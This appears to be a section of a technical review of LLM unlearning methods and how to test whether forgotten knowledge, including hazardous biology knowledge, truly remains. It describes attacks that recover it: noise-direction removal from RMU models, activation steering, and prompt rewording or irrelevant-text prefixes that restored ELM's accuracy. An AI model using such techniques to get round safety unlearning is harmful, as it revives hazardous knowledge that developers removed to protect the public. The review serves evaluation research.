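Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that knew nothing about the text and guessed uniformly would give each token a probability of about 10^−5. Gradient ascent pushed the probabilities of tokens in the forgotten text dozens of orders of magnitude below that. Adding the retain loss reduced the damage to general text about tenfold but hardly helped the neighbouring text.

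DPO, unlike NPO, trains the model toward a preferred reply, yet it raised the perplexity of forget-domain text as much as NPO did. These perplexity figures therefore show how much a method lowers the probability of that text, but not what the model writes instead.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO, short for negative preference optimization, keeps the aim of gradient ascent but weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Let r = π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the probability of the forgotten answer relative to the original model. The loss is

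ℓ_NPO = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β).

The loss can't fall below zero, and it approaches zero as r approaches zero. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, it would be gradient ascent again, apart from a constant factor and an added constant. It also turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

The gradient of ℓ_NPO is the gradient of ℓ_GA multiplied by a weight,

W = 2r^β/(r^β + 1).

At the start, r and W are both 1. With β at 0.1, W is still about 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely as before, and it falls to about 0.18 when r is 10^−10. The weight for gradient ascent stays at 1. Because r covers the whole answer, a 20-token answer reaches 10^−10 once each token is about a third as likely as it was.

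*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, for a simple two-class model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO.

NPO therefore collapses more slowly, but it still has no target text. TOFU models trained with NPO and a retain loss often wrote well-formed sentences with the wrong facts. The proposed explanation is that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the NPO loss works against the specific facts. Consistent with this, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 brought the models closer to the retain model on both forgotten and retained questions. Raising it further, to 5, worsened the match on forgotten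 questions.

Other NPO models have done much worse. The one that Mekala and colleagues tested seldom gave sensible answers, and *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one that wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The results in the perplexity table are also mixed, with perplexity almost unchanged on general text but far higher on forget-domain text than ignorance would explain. One possible reason NPO went that far despite its shrinking weight is that common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller gradients don't always mean smaller steps.

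### Representation misdirection

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the model's output and changes its hidden states. Li and colleagues pick a layer, draw a random direction u of length 1 before training starts, and keep it fixed. The loss has two parts:

ℓ_RMU = E_forget[ ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² ] + α·E_retain[ ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖² ].

Here h_θ(t) is the hidden state at that layer for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's hidden state for the same token, and each E is an average over the tokens in a set of texts. The forget term pulls every hidden state on hazardous text towards one long random vector of length c. The retain term keeps hidden states on ordinary text close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, the chosen layer was layer 7, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. Training changed weights only in layers 5 to 7.

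An earlier version steered hidden states in a "novice" direction, much as ELM later did with probabilities. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered. The effect came from increasing the norm of the hidden states, which left the later layers unable to process them.

This loss doesn't refer to words, so it doesn't determine what the model writes about hazardous subjects. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* why the output tends to be nonsense. If training succeeds completely, every forget-domain token has almost the same hidden state at the chosen layer. The later layers then receive almost no information about the prompt, and their logits vary more or less at random around fixed values. To check this, they had an RMU model generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and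 recorded the highest logit each time. These logits were generally lower than the original model's, so the RMU model generated tokens with less confidence.

The length of the target matters too. With that length, c, set to 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in later ones, where hidden states are already longer than 6.5. Dang and colleagues fixed this by setting the target's length to a multiple of the length of each text's original hidden state. At layer 7, their version lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for plain RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about two points.

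*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) finds that one forget-domain token in an otherwise ordinary question can be enough to make an RMU model misbehave. It compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model.

Unlearning can lower a model's score without a random vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) shifted forget-domain hidden states either in a random direction or in a direction associated with truthful answers. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random direction and to 28.2% with the truthful one. The truthful direction also raised Zephyr-7B's score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 55.0% to 62.3%. This suggests that some of an RMU model's behavior after unlearning depends on an arbitrary choice of vector and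 has little to do with how much the model forgot. The higher TruthfulQA score isn't evidence that the model wrote well about the forget domain, because the test barely covers hazardous biology.

### Methods built to resist recovery

Three other methods disrupt a model's internal processing in the hope of making knowledge harder to bring back.

Representation noising (Rosati et al., 2024) trains the hidden states for harmful text to resemble random noise throughout the network. It also adds a gradient-ascent term on the same text and uses a retain loss to preserve the model's other capabilities. The method is meant to leave little useful information in any layer for later fine-tuning to recover.

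Representation rerouting, which Zou and others published in the same year under the name "circuit breaking", uses no fixed target vector. Its forget loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original hidden states, with negative values counted as zero. Any hidden state at right angles to the original brings this loss to zero. A retain loss again keeps the hidden states for ordinary text close to their original values. A model trained this way may begin a harmful reply and then switch to nonsense.

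Tamper-resistant training (TAR), also from 2024, simulates attacks during training. Tamirisa and others first scramble the model's hidden states on the forget domain. They then repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on that domain and adjust the original weights so that the copy still does badly afterward. For hazardous knowledge, doing badly means spreading its predictions over many tokens. A retain loss and a penalty on changed hidden states protect the model's other abilities.

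### Three causes of gibberish

A model may write gibberish about a subject because the knowledge is gone, because it still has the knowledge but can't express it in text, or because the whole model is damaged.

Losing knowledge doesn't by itself make a model babble, since a retain model still writes good sentences. If erasure causes the babble, the training must also have destroyed whatever the model needs to write about the subject at all. This could happen if the same weights store the knowledge and support writing about the subject. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, suggest a mechanism of this kind for part of RMU's effect. Neurons that used to contribute relevant information in response to hazardous text may now add noise instead, so their old contribution no longer exists. The paper's early experiments on this were inconclusive.

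Most of their evidence suggests that the knowledge is still in the model but the model can't reach it. They compared an RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original and found that the hidden states on hazardous prompts suddenly became much longer just after layer 7, as expected from the loss. They estimated the direction of this added noise and removed it from the hidden states. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity. Because this involved no further training, most of the knowledge behind the recovered answers must have survived unlearning. The estimate did use the original model, but a single direction can hardly carry the answers to more than a thousand questions.

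The rest of the accuracy didn't come back, and fluent text could return without the original answer. Asked about drug resistance in influenza, the RMU model had printed "The" and a long run of blank lines. With the noise removed, it wrote a fluent sentence saying that no mutation of the kind asked about was known, whereas the original model had named one. A co-author of the WMDP paper replied under the post that "circuit breaking" might describe RMU better than "unlearning". *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeated the test on a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with RMU and recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. But in a small sample of the answers that had changed, only 40% came with an explanation that supported the right choice.

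Whole-model damage is easier to spot because it also shows on prompts unrelated to the forget set. In the perplexity table, gradient ascent made perplexity on general text a thousand times higher, while RMU left it unchanged. Li and colleagues found that LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random replies, reduced Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. The model still answered 59.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% before. It could no longer hold a conversation on any subject, but it had kept nearly all of the hazardous knowledge that the questions test.

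### How damage can pass for removal

To answer a question in writing, a model needs the fact, a working path from the fact to its output, and the general ability to form a sentence. A wrong or empty answer means at least one of these is missing. For example, a hypothetical model whose weights hold 80% of the answers, but which writes only one readable reply in twenty, would get 4% of the questions right if readability didn't depend on the question. A model that holds 4% of the answers and always writes clearly would get the same score.

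The problem affects any score based on generated text, including word overlap with the right answer and grades from another language model. Lee and colleagues noticed it when they compressed unlearned models by storing the weights less precisely. Word overlap with the forgotten answers fell for some of them, but this may not mean deeper forgetting, because compression can lower the score just by making the writing worse. They therefore changed their test of evaluation metrics to penalise a metric when its score rises or falls.

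Multiple-choice questions avoid part of the problem, since the model only has to rank four letters. They would have revealed knowledge that remained after LLMU, but they don't reveal what remains after RMU, because RMU introduces noise at layer 7 that disrupts the ranking of the letters as much as it disrupts a sentence.

Automated searches for attack prompts have the same weakness. The search that Li and colleagues ran against RMU chooses words by calculating gradients, which estimate how changes to the prompt would affect the probability of a desired reply. Dang and colleagues (2024) show that RMU pushes these gradients towards zero, because the hidden states at the chosen layer barely depend on the prompt. The search then has nothing to guide it, even if the later layers still hold the answer. If the path from the prompt to those layers is broken, we should expect the search to yield only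 gibberish, as it did over 2,500 steps.

Even relearning can mislead when the whole model is damaged, because the damage can look like removal of knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou gave their unlearned models the same small amount of relearning. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on forget-domain questions, while the gradient-ascent and gradient-difference models regained about one point at most. Ataee and Triantafillou attributed the small gains to collapse, since these two models had also lost most of their general abilities.

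A damaged model may need repair before tests can detect the knowledge it still has. The gradient-difference model in *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* began at chance, with 24.9% on MMLU and 26.4% on WMDP biology. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, it scored 54.7% and 54.1%. The paper treats the biology result as confounded, because the gain might only reflect the return of general ability. This objection is fair, since without a retain model we can't say how many of these questions a capable model would get right without knowing the biology. But the maths problems didn't teach the model virology, so any biology it used in its new answers had survived in the damaged weights.

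## What the hidden states still contain

Tests on hidden states avoid some of the confusion caused by damage to the model, because they don't need the unlearned model to write a sentence or rank the letters of four multiple-choice answers. A researcher runs the model on text about the subject it was meant to forget, records the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and looks for signs of the knowledge in them.

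These tests can still miss knowledge, because a fact stored in the weights appears in the hidden states only if the model retrieves it while processing the test's text.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. *LUMOS* (2026) uses probes to test whether hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each question appears twice in the probe's training data, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. The probe takes the hidden state h at the last token of each text and computes

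p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones. Every layer gets its own probe, and the final score comes from the layer whose probe does best on a separate set of questions.

A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few examples may find a pattern that fits them by chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) therefore also trains a control probe on randomly shuffled labels, and subtracts its accuracy on new examples from the real probe's. Despite this control, a probe could still do well because right answers tend to sound more plausible than wrong ones, which would be true even in a model that had never seen the facts. Only a retain model would show how much of the accuracy comes from this difference in plausibility.

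*Who's Harry Potter?* led to an early use of probes to test unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich released the unlearned model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge of the books. Lynch and colleagues trained probes on it and on the original Llama-2, using labelled questions about the series. On the easier questions, the probes did about equally well on both models, and clearly better than Llama-2 did when answering directly.

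They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. They needed labels only to tell which end of the direction meant "true". On the easier questions, it again gave similar results for both models, though it failed at some layers of the unlearned one. On the harder questions, it barely matched the models' own answers. There was no retain model, so we can't tell how much of the probes' success came from plausible guessing. But the fine-tuning changed the model's answers far more than it changed what a probe could find.

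### Traces of a memorised secret

A probe's perfect score can also mean less than it seems to. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a very small model, with about 810,000 weights, to complete one sentence with a secret. They then applied five unlearning methods and trained a probe on each resulting model. One method was SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities and adjusts for answer length.

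| Method | Probability of the secret | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.0 | 382 | 1.000 |
| NPO | 5.5 × 10^−13 | 4.8 | 1.000 |
| SimNPO | 1.2 × 10^−4 | 3.9 | 1.000 |
| RMU | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 403 | 1.000 |
| Refusals | 4.2 × 10^−8 | 4.7 | 1.000 |

Before unlearning, the model's perplexity on other text was 1.39. It generated one character at a time from a set of 43, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 43. Gradient ascent and RMU left the model much worse than random guessing, while refusal training left it fairly usable, yet the probe scored 1.000 after all three methods.

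The perfect scores are weak evidence because each model had memorised only one secret. A probe can tell one string from others without detecting anything about memory. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that this test could hardly have produced a lower score, so they trained another model on nine memorised sentence openings and nine controls. They tested each probe on an opening it had not seen in training, so the probe had to detect something that memorised text shares.

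They then trained this model, the student, to imitate a "clean teacher", a network of the same design that had seen the same openings with a new random ending each time. The teacher had no fixed endings to memorise, so it serves as a retain model. After this training, the student gave the secrets a probability of about 0.00003, down from 0.98, and predicted other text almost exactly as well as before. But the probe still scored 0.922 on the student, compared with 0.661 on the teacher. This is good evidence that a model can write like one that never learned the secrets and still differ from it internally.

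The probe's results don't show that anyone could recover the secrets from the student. The probe detects whether the model has memorised an opening, and a model might encode that without encoding how the sentence ends. Rupa and Andy showed that the signal a probe detects can be separate from the information a model needs to recite a text. They studied Pythia-70M, a small public model that had memorised several software licences, and removed the direction that the probe used from the hidden states at one layer. The probe's advantage over a control at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the licences, and the probability of each token fell by about 11% at most.

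Part of the probe's advantage on Pythia-70M did not come from memory. A copy of the model with random weights still gave an average advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. The comparison of unlearning methods on Pythia-70M is also weak. The probe scored 0.929 at the last layer both before unlearning and after each of gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training. But with shuffled labels, the probe reaches 0.929 about one time in twenty when the best score from five layers is used.

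Low probe accuracy can mislead too. Rupa and Andy propose an unlearning method that trains the model to remove the difference that the probe detects. After they applied it to Pythia-70M, a newly trained probe at the last layer got every test item wrong. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so 0% accuracy doesn't prove erasure. Accuracy far below chance is as informative as accuracy far above it, and a probe finds nothing when its accuracy is close to chance.

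### Near-chance probes on ELM and RMU

Gandikota and colleagues trained probes to answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity from the hidden states of Zephyr-7B. They probed the model after unlearning with either ELM, whose training target keeps the output fluent, or RMU, which often makes the model produce gibberish. The probes' accuracy was close to chance at every layer after either method. It was higher after representation noising, especially on cybersecurity.

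Near-chance probe accuracy is weak evidence that unlearning removed a model's knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that removing the noise RMU adds restores most of the model's lost accuracy in biology. Yet probes on a model unlearned with the same method detected almost none of the knowledge. Presumably, the noise stops the later layers from working out the answer, so the hidden states don't contain it for a probe to detect.

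ELM's early-layer adapters might hide knowledge in a similar way. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) raised an ELM model's accuracy on supposedly forgotten questions to as much as 57.3% just by changing the prompts. We would not expect this from near-chance probe results.

On forget-domain text, both ELM and RMU make the length of the hidden states abnormal in the early layers. In the ELM model the length returns to normal by the middle layers, but in the RMU model it stays abnormal through to the output. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this late disruption is why RMU models write so badly. If so, fluency here depends on whether the later layers receive the kind of input they normally receive. They could receive it whether or not the model still contains the forgotten facts, so the normal lengths help explain ELM's fluency but are weaker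 evidence of what ELM removed.

### Reading a layer through the output

The logit lens needs no training. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)).

After the last layer, the model rescales this list and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. The list has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the same final step earlier:

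logits_ℓ = W·Norm(h_ℓ).

Applying the model's output layer to the hidden state at layer ℓ gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. If the correct answer, such as the name of a town, has a high probability halfway through the network and a low one at the end, the later layers are suppressing it.

However, the final step was trained for the last layer and may not suit the others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes one such mismatch in the rescaling. A "tuned lens" corrects for this by learning a separate adjustment for each layer (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026), but this again requires training. Unlearning makes the mismatch worse if it changes how the middle layers represent a fact. The fact may still be there in a form that later layers can use but W can't.

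### Activation patching

Probes and the logit lens observe a hidden state, while activation patching tests how it affects another run of a model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes the ordinary version, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from another prompt, and runs the remaining layers. The change in the output shows what the replaced numbers contributed.

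To test unlearning, Lee and colleagues run the same text through the unlearned model and the original, and patch hidden states from the unlearned model into the original. The original's later layers can still use the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

The Unlearning Depth Score requires three models: the original, the unlearned one and a retain model. For each question and answer in TOFU's forget set, it uses the part of the answer that states the fact, such as "historical fiction" in a sentence about an author's genre. The models receive the correct text up to each token of that part, so the score depends on the probability of the right words and not on whether the unlearned model would have written them.

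The calculation first copies the retain model's hidden states into the original at one layer, in the positions that predict the fact. Let Δ₁ be the resulting drop in the average log-probability of the fact's tokens. This is the cost of replacing a knowing model's states at that layer with an ignorant model's. Repeating the step with the unlearned model's states gives a second drop, Δ₂. The ratio

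r = Δ₂/Δ₁

is close to 0 if the unlearned model's states work nearly as well as the original's, and close to 1 if they are as unhelpful as the retain model's. Lee and colleagues set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1.

They then average over the layers, giving more weight to those where ignorance costs more:

score = Σ(Δ₁·r)/ΣΔ₁.

The sums leave out layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less. Averaging the scores for all the questions gives the score for the model.

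The original model can undo some of the damage from a patch. The patch replaces only the states that predict the fact, so later layers can still retrieve the answer from the original model's own states for the question. This probably explains why patching the earliest layers does so little damage. The same repair happens with patches from the retain model, though, so the ratio partly accounts for it.

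Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained with IdkDPO to prefer refusals over the forgotten answers. The forgotten fact in this example is the genre "historical fiction". The table shows some of the layers, and its last row covers all the layers that count.

| Layer | Δ₁ (retain model) | Δ₂ (unlearned model) | Patching ratio | Logit-lens ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
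| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Score | | | 0.209 | 0.801 |

At the last layer, the retain model's states lower the log-probability by 1.713, which leaves each token with about 18% of its former probability on average. The unlearned model's states lower it by 0.436, which leaves about 65%. The unlearned model's drop is about a quarter of the retain model's (0.436/1.713 = 0.254), so by this measure unlearning removed only about a quarter of the knowledge.

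The logit-lens column shows the same comparison, using the lens instead of patching. Both methods give 0.254 at the last layer because no layers remain after it, so patching there amounts to applying the original's output step. The results differ sharply at earlier layers. At layer 13, the lens gives "historical fiction" a lower probability in the unlearned model than in the retain model, which was never trained on this author. Yet patching the same hidden state into the original lowers the log-probability by only 0.299.

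Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed the form of the information, and that the original's remaining layers can convert it back. The original loses 1.299 when given the retain model's state at layer 13, so it can't be supplying the whole answer itself at that point. An auditor using the lens would have concluded that this fact was mostly gone.

They also checked the score on models whose training was known. At the smallest size, Llama models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored about 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, and two larger sizes gave similar results. They then compared 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 that were not. In a random pair with one model from each group, the one not trained on the forget set has the higher score 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

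### How the methods rank

Lee and colleagues applied eight methods to Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to make it forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. They tried at least 18 settings for each method and chose one to report.

| Method | What replaces the forgotten answer | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | The original's predictions, with the right token lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Plausible false answers | 0.816 |
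| SimNPO | No target | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Refusals | 0.686 |
| RMU | No target; scrambles hidden states | 0.667 |
| NPO | No target | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | No target | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Refusals | 0.251 |

The four methods with a fluent target average 0.66, and the four without one average 0.64. If fluent targets usually led to hiding, we would expect a larger gap. The two highest scores and the lowest all belong to methods with a fluent target. Only the two highest, UNDIAL and AltPO, exceed 0.77, the threshold that best separated models that had seen the forget set from models that had not.

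The ranking is better evidence about training objectives than about gibberish. The formula for choosing a setting rewarded models that forgot the answers, resembled the retain model, kept their abilities and gave fewer gibberish replies on the forget set, so the settings chosen for NPO and gradient difference were probably among their more fluent ones. A collapsed gradient-difference model might have scored much higher than 0.515.

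Training settings also mattered about as much as methods. When Lee and colleagues added the depth score to the selection formula, they chose an NPO model trained with a higher learning rate. Its depth score was 0.199 higher, at about 0.82, which is level with AltPO. This fits the suggestion that depth depends at least as much on how far training moves the weights as on what the model learns to write.

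UNDIAL's first place is less secure than it looks because the score caps ratios at 1, so a model that has overshot the retain model scores the same as one that matches it exactly. UNDIAL scored only 0.09 out of 1 on a separate measure of how closely each model resembles the retain model when an outsider looks for traces of training data. Overshooting is a likely explanation, since UNDIAL used a γ of 10, which can push the correct token's probability far below what a model without the knowledge would give it.

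RMU's score may be too high for a different reason. Copying a noisy state into the original model disrupts that model's later layers too, which lowers the answer's probability and raises the score even if removing the noise would recover the fact. Patching can detect information that unlearning has moved into a slightly different form, but not information that it has masked with noise.

All these scores come from one small model and one set of invented authors. Lee and colleagues used the larger Llama models only to check the score, not to rank the methods. The score covers short facts, not longer explanations, and it needs a retain model to supply Δ₁. Ranking the 150 models by Δ₂ alone gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), but Δ₂ alone doesn't show how far any of them is from a model that never learned the facts.

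### Yes/no questions under refusal training

IdkNLL, which trains the model to refuse, scored between 0.04 and 0.25 depending on the settings. Lee and colleagues broke down the results for one of these models by question type.

| Type of answer | Questions | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
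| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

They attribute the difference to the meaning of "I don't know". The phrase works as a kind of denial when the right answer is "yes", so learning it changes how the model represents the answer. It doesn't relate to a person's name or a book title in this way, so for those questions only the output changes.

Another possible explanation is the design of the test. When an answer starts with "Yes", that word is where a refusal would begin, so training on refusals has to make it less likely. For a name, the test supplies "The author's full name is" and measures the probability of what follows. Refusal training has little effect that far into an answer. Measuring the first word of every answer would help to separate these explanations, because if this one is correct, the changes should be deeper for all types of question.

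On either account, the model can still supply most of the facts once its answer is past the point of refusing. LUNAR, another method that produces fluent refusals, has a similar weakness. *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, compares a LUNAR model's hidden states on refused and answered prompts and finds they differ most at layer 22 of 32, where LUNAR made its change. After part of that difference was removed, the model correctly answered about 45% of the questions it was meant to have forgotten how to answer at the first attempt. Removing too much produced gibberish, and removing too little produced realistic but wrong answers.

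### The geometry of a known subject

Peleg and colleagues look for signs of knowledge in how hidden states are arranged, using a method that needs no retain model. They copy a question and answer about Harry Potter, replacing the real names with invented ones, so that Harry becomes "Alex Ryden". They then subtract the copy's average hidden state from the original's, which cancels much of what the two texts share, such as grammar. The difference should reflect what the model associates with the real names.

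If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions for different questions. To measure this, Peleg and colleagues divide the questions into ten groups, average the differences within each group, and scale each average to length 1. The spread is the mean squared distance between the ten resulting vectors:

spread = 2 − 2·c,

where c is the average cosine similarity between them. A spread of 0 means that all ten point the same way. In Llama-3-8B before any unlearning, the spread was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors in TOFU. It was also lower for Harry Potter in the other nine models they tested.

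That comparison is limited because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern many unrelated authors. Differences for unrelated authors might point in different directions even in a model with full knowledge of them.

Peleg and colleagues then used several methods to make Llama-3-8B forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the right ones, and tried activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to bring back an answer. For each of 25 questions, they sampled 500 short replies with steering and 500 without, and scored how often words from the right answer appeared. The steering result is 0.5 if steering makes no difference and 1 if it always helps. These are the results for gradient ascent.

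| Subject | Spread before | Spread after | Answer overlap after | Steering result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Star Wars | 0.529 | 0.797 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Shakespeare | 0.416 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Peleg and colleagues report that gradient ascent removed all overlap between the model's answers and the right ones but left the geometry of the hidden states nearly unchanged. The geometry did stay nearly unchanged for Harry Potter, but the spread of the hidden states rose by half for Star Wars and by four fifths for Shakespeare. They also say that RMU changed the geometry more noticeably, but on Llama-3-8B it hardly changed the spread for any of the three subjects. It hardly changed the answers either, so this version of RMU may have been too weak.

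Steering also failed most consistently after gradient ascent. Across three models and three subjects, the score was exactly 0.500 in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama-2 on Shakespeare, it was 0.020, meaning the right words were almost always more common without steering. On Llama-3-8B, the other methods scored between 0.62 and 0.95. The steering test therefore suggests that gradient ascent removed the knowledge, although the Harry Potter geometry suggests that it was intact.

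Damage to the model's ability to generate text could explain both results. If gradient ascent left the model unable to write anything sensible about Harry Potter, the overlap would be zero regardless of what knowledge remained in the model, and steering toward the right answer would fail because the model couldn't write it. The spread would be unaffected, because measuring it doesn't require generated text.

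The scores support this explanation. With steering, the average frequency of the right words was 0.000, and the result of exactly 0.500 would follow if the score without steering was also zero. Ignorance alone would not produce these zeros, because a model that knew nothing about Harry Potter but could still write would sometimes produce a word from the right answer in 500 attempts. Peleg and colleagues also mention that gradient ascent could push the log-probability of some forget-set text below −200. That is a probability below about 10^−87, far lower than an ignorant model would give.

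In the study's own check, however, all three of these models kept at least 80% of their former overlap with the right answers on unrelated questions. The breakdown would therefore have to be mostly confined to the forgotten subject, which is surprising for a version of gradient ascent with no retain loss.

Even if unlearning broke the generator, it may also have removed the facts. The texts used to measure the spread include the answers, so the model doesn't have to recall them. A low spread may mean that the model still associates Harry Potter's name with wizards, even if it can no longer recall who taught him Potions. Across all the unlearned models, the spread also had no correlation with steering success (0.00). A better test would first restore the model's ability to write about Harry Potter without showing it any facts from the books, and then try steering again.

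## Recovering knowledge by changing the prompt

A prompt test changes how an unlearned model is asked for the forgotten knowledge, without changing the model's weights. The reasoning, as *REBEL* (2026) puts it, is that if unlearning has removed a fact, no wording of the question should reliably bring it out. Researchers have rephrased questions, translated them, put irrelevant text in front of them and shown the model worked examples first. They have also used automated searches to find suffixes (strings of tokens added to the end of a prompt).

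If one of these changes brings the answers back, the knowledge was still in the weights, because irrelevant text doesn't teach a model virology. This holds only if the prompt doesn't give the answer away and the model scores better than a model without the knowledge would by guessing. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which tests eight sets of attacks on NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, counts a reply as a leak when a grader scores it above 0.2. Some replies could pass such a low threshold by luck, so it matters how often the same attacks get replies above 0.2 from a retain model.

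As with any recovery test, failure proves much less, since nobody can try every prompt.

### Answering more often

An early set of prompt tests, in Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), seemed to show very large recoveries. Doshi and Stickland applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version of LLMU used gradient ascent and a retain loss, without the training on random replies. They then tried worked examples, rephrasings and translations, and reported the most effective change for each model. The results on the WMDP biology questions follow, with the plain prompt first and the best altered prompt second.

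| Model | Right answers | Questions answered | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59% → 49% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 30% → 30% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 69% → 33% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39% → 32% |

The middle column is the first divided by the last. Doshi and Stickland counted a reply without a valid letter as wrong, so a model could score 3% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Most of the improvement came from models answering more questions, not from answering more accurately. After the change, the RMU models were right about 30% of the time when they answered, which is not far above guessing.

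The LLMU version of Llama kept a good deal of its biology knowledge. It answered 77% of the questions and got 37.4% of the total right, while guessing on the ones it answered would have given about 19%. The original model got 71.0%.

Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning teaches the model a filter that makes it refuse hazardous questions but leaves the information in place. Their prompt results for RMU only weakly support this. Their better evidence is that all four models regained roughly their original accuracy after further training on ordinary web text. Neither unlearning method trains the model to write anything fluent about the forget domain, so if Doshi and Stickland are right, a filter can produce gibberish as well as polite refusals.

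### Irrelevant text and ELM

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues tried to distinguish models that don't know an answer from models that just don't give it. They scored each model on the letter it printed, and also on which of the four answer letters had the highest logit, whatever the model printed. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% on the biology questions before unlearning and about 30% after either RMU or ELM.

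The two models reached 30% in different ways. Averaged over the reworded questions, the ELM model printed a valid letter about 90% of the time and the RMU model only about 40%. On the plain questions, the RMU model was right 39% of the time when its top choice was a valid letter. When its top choice wasn't a valid letter, the valid letter with the highest logit was right 25% of the time, which is chance. If the model had known the answers and only failed to print them, that accuracy should have been above chance. Jang and colleagues suspect that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge were really changes in answer format.

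But putting irrelevant text in front of the questions recovered a lot of knowledge from ELM. Rephrasing the questions, simplifying their vocabulary or translating them left its accuracy at around 30%. Irrelevant text raised accuracy to about 39% in two languages and to 57.3% in a third, where ELM's advantage over guessing was almost four fifths of the original model's. Translating the questions into the third language didn't raise accuracy, so the effect didn't come from asking about biology in a language that ELM's training had missed.

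The same added text raised accuracy on the logit measure by 18 to 25 points in each of five ELM models, built on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3.

The probe results followed the same pattern. On plain questions, probes found almost nothing in either model, as in the tests by Gandikota and colleagues. When the irrelevant text came before the questions, probes did well on the ELM model but still found nothing in the RMU model. Jang and colleagues describe ELM as suppressing knowledge at the output, but this result suggests that the suppression happens earlier. If the model had computed the answer and suppressed it only at the output, a probe should have found it on the plain questions too. More likely, ELM's early-layer adapters normally block retrieval, and the added text bypasses them. Jang and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

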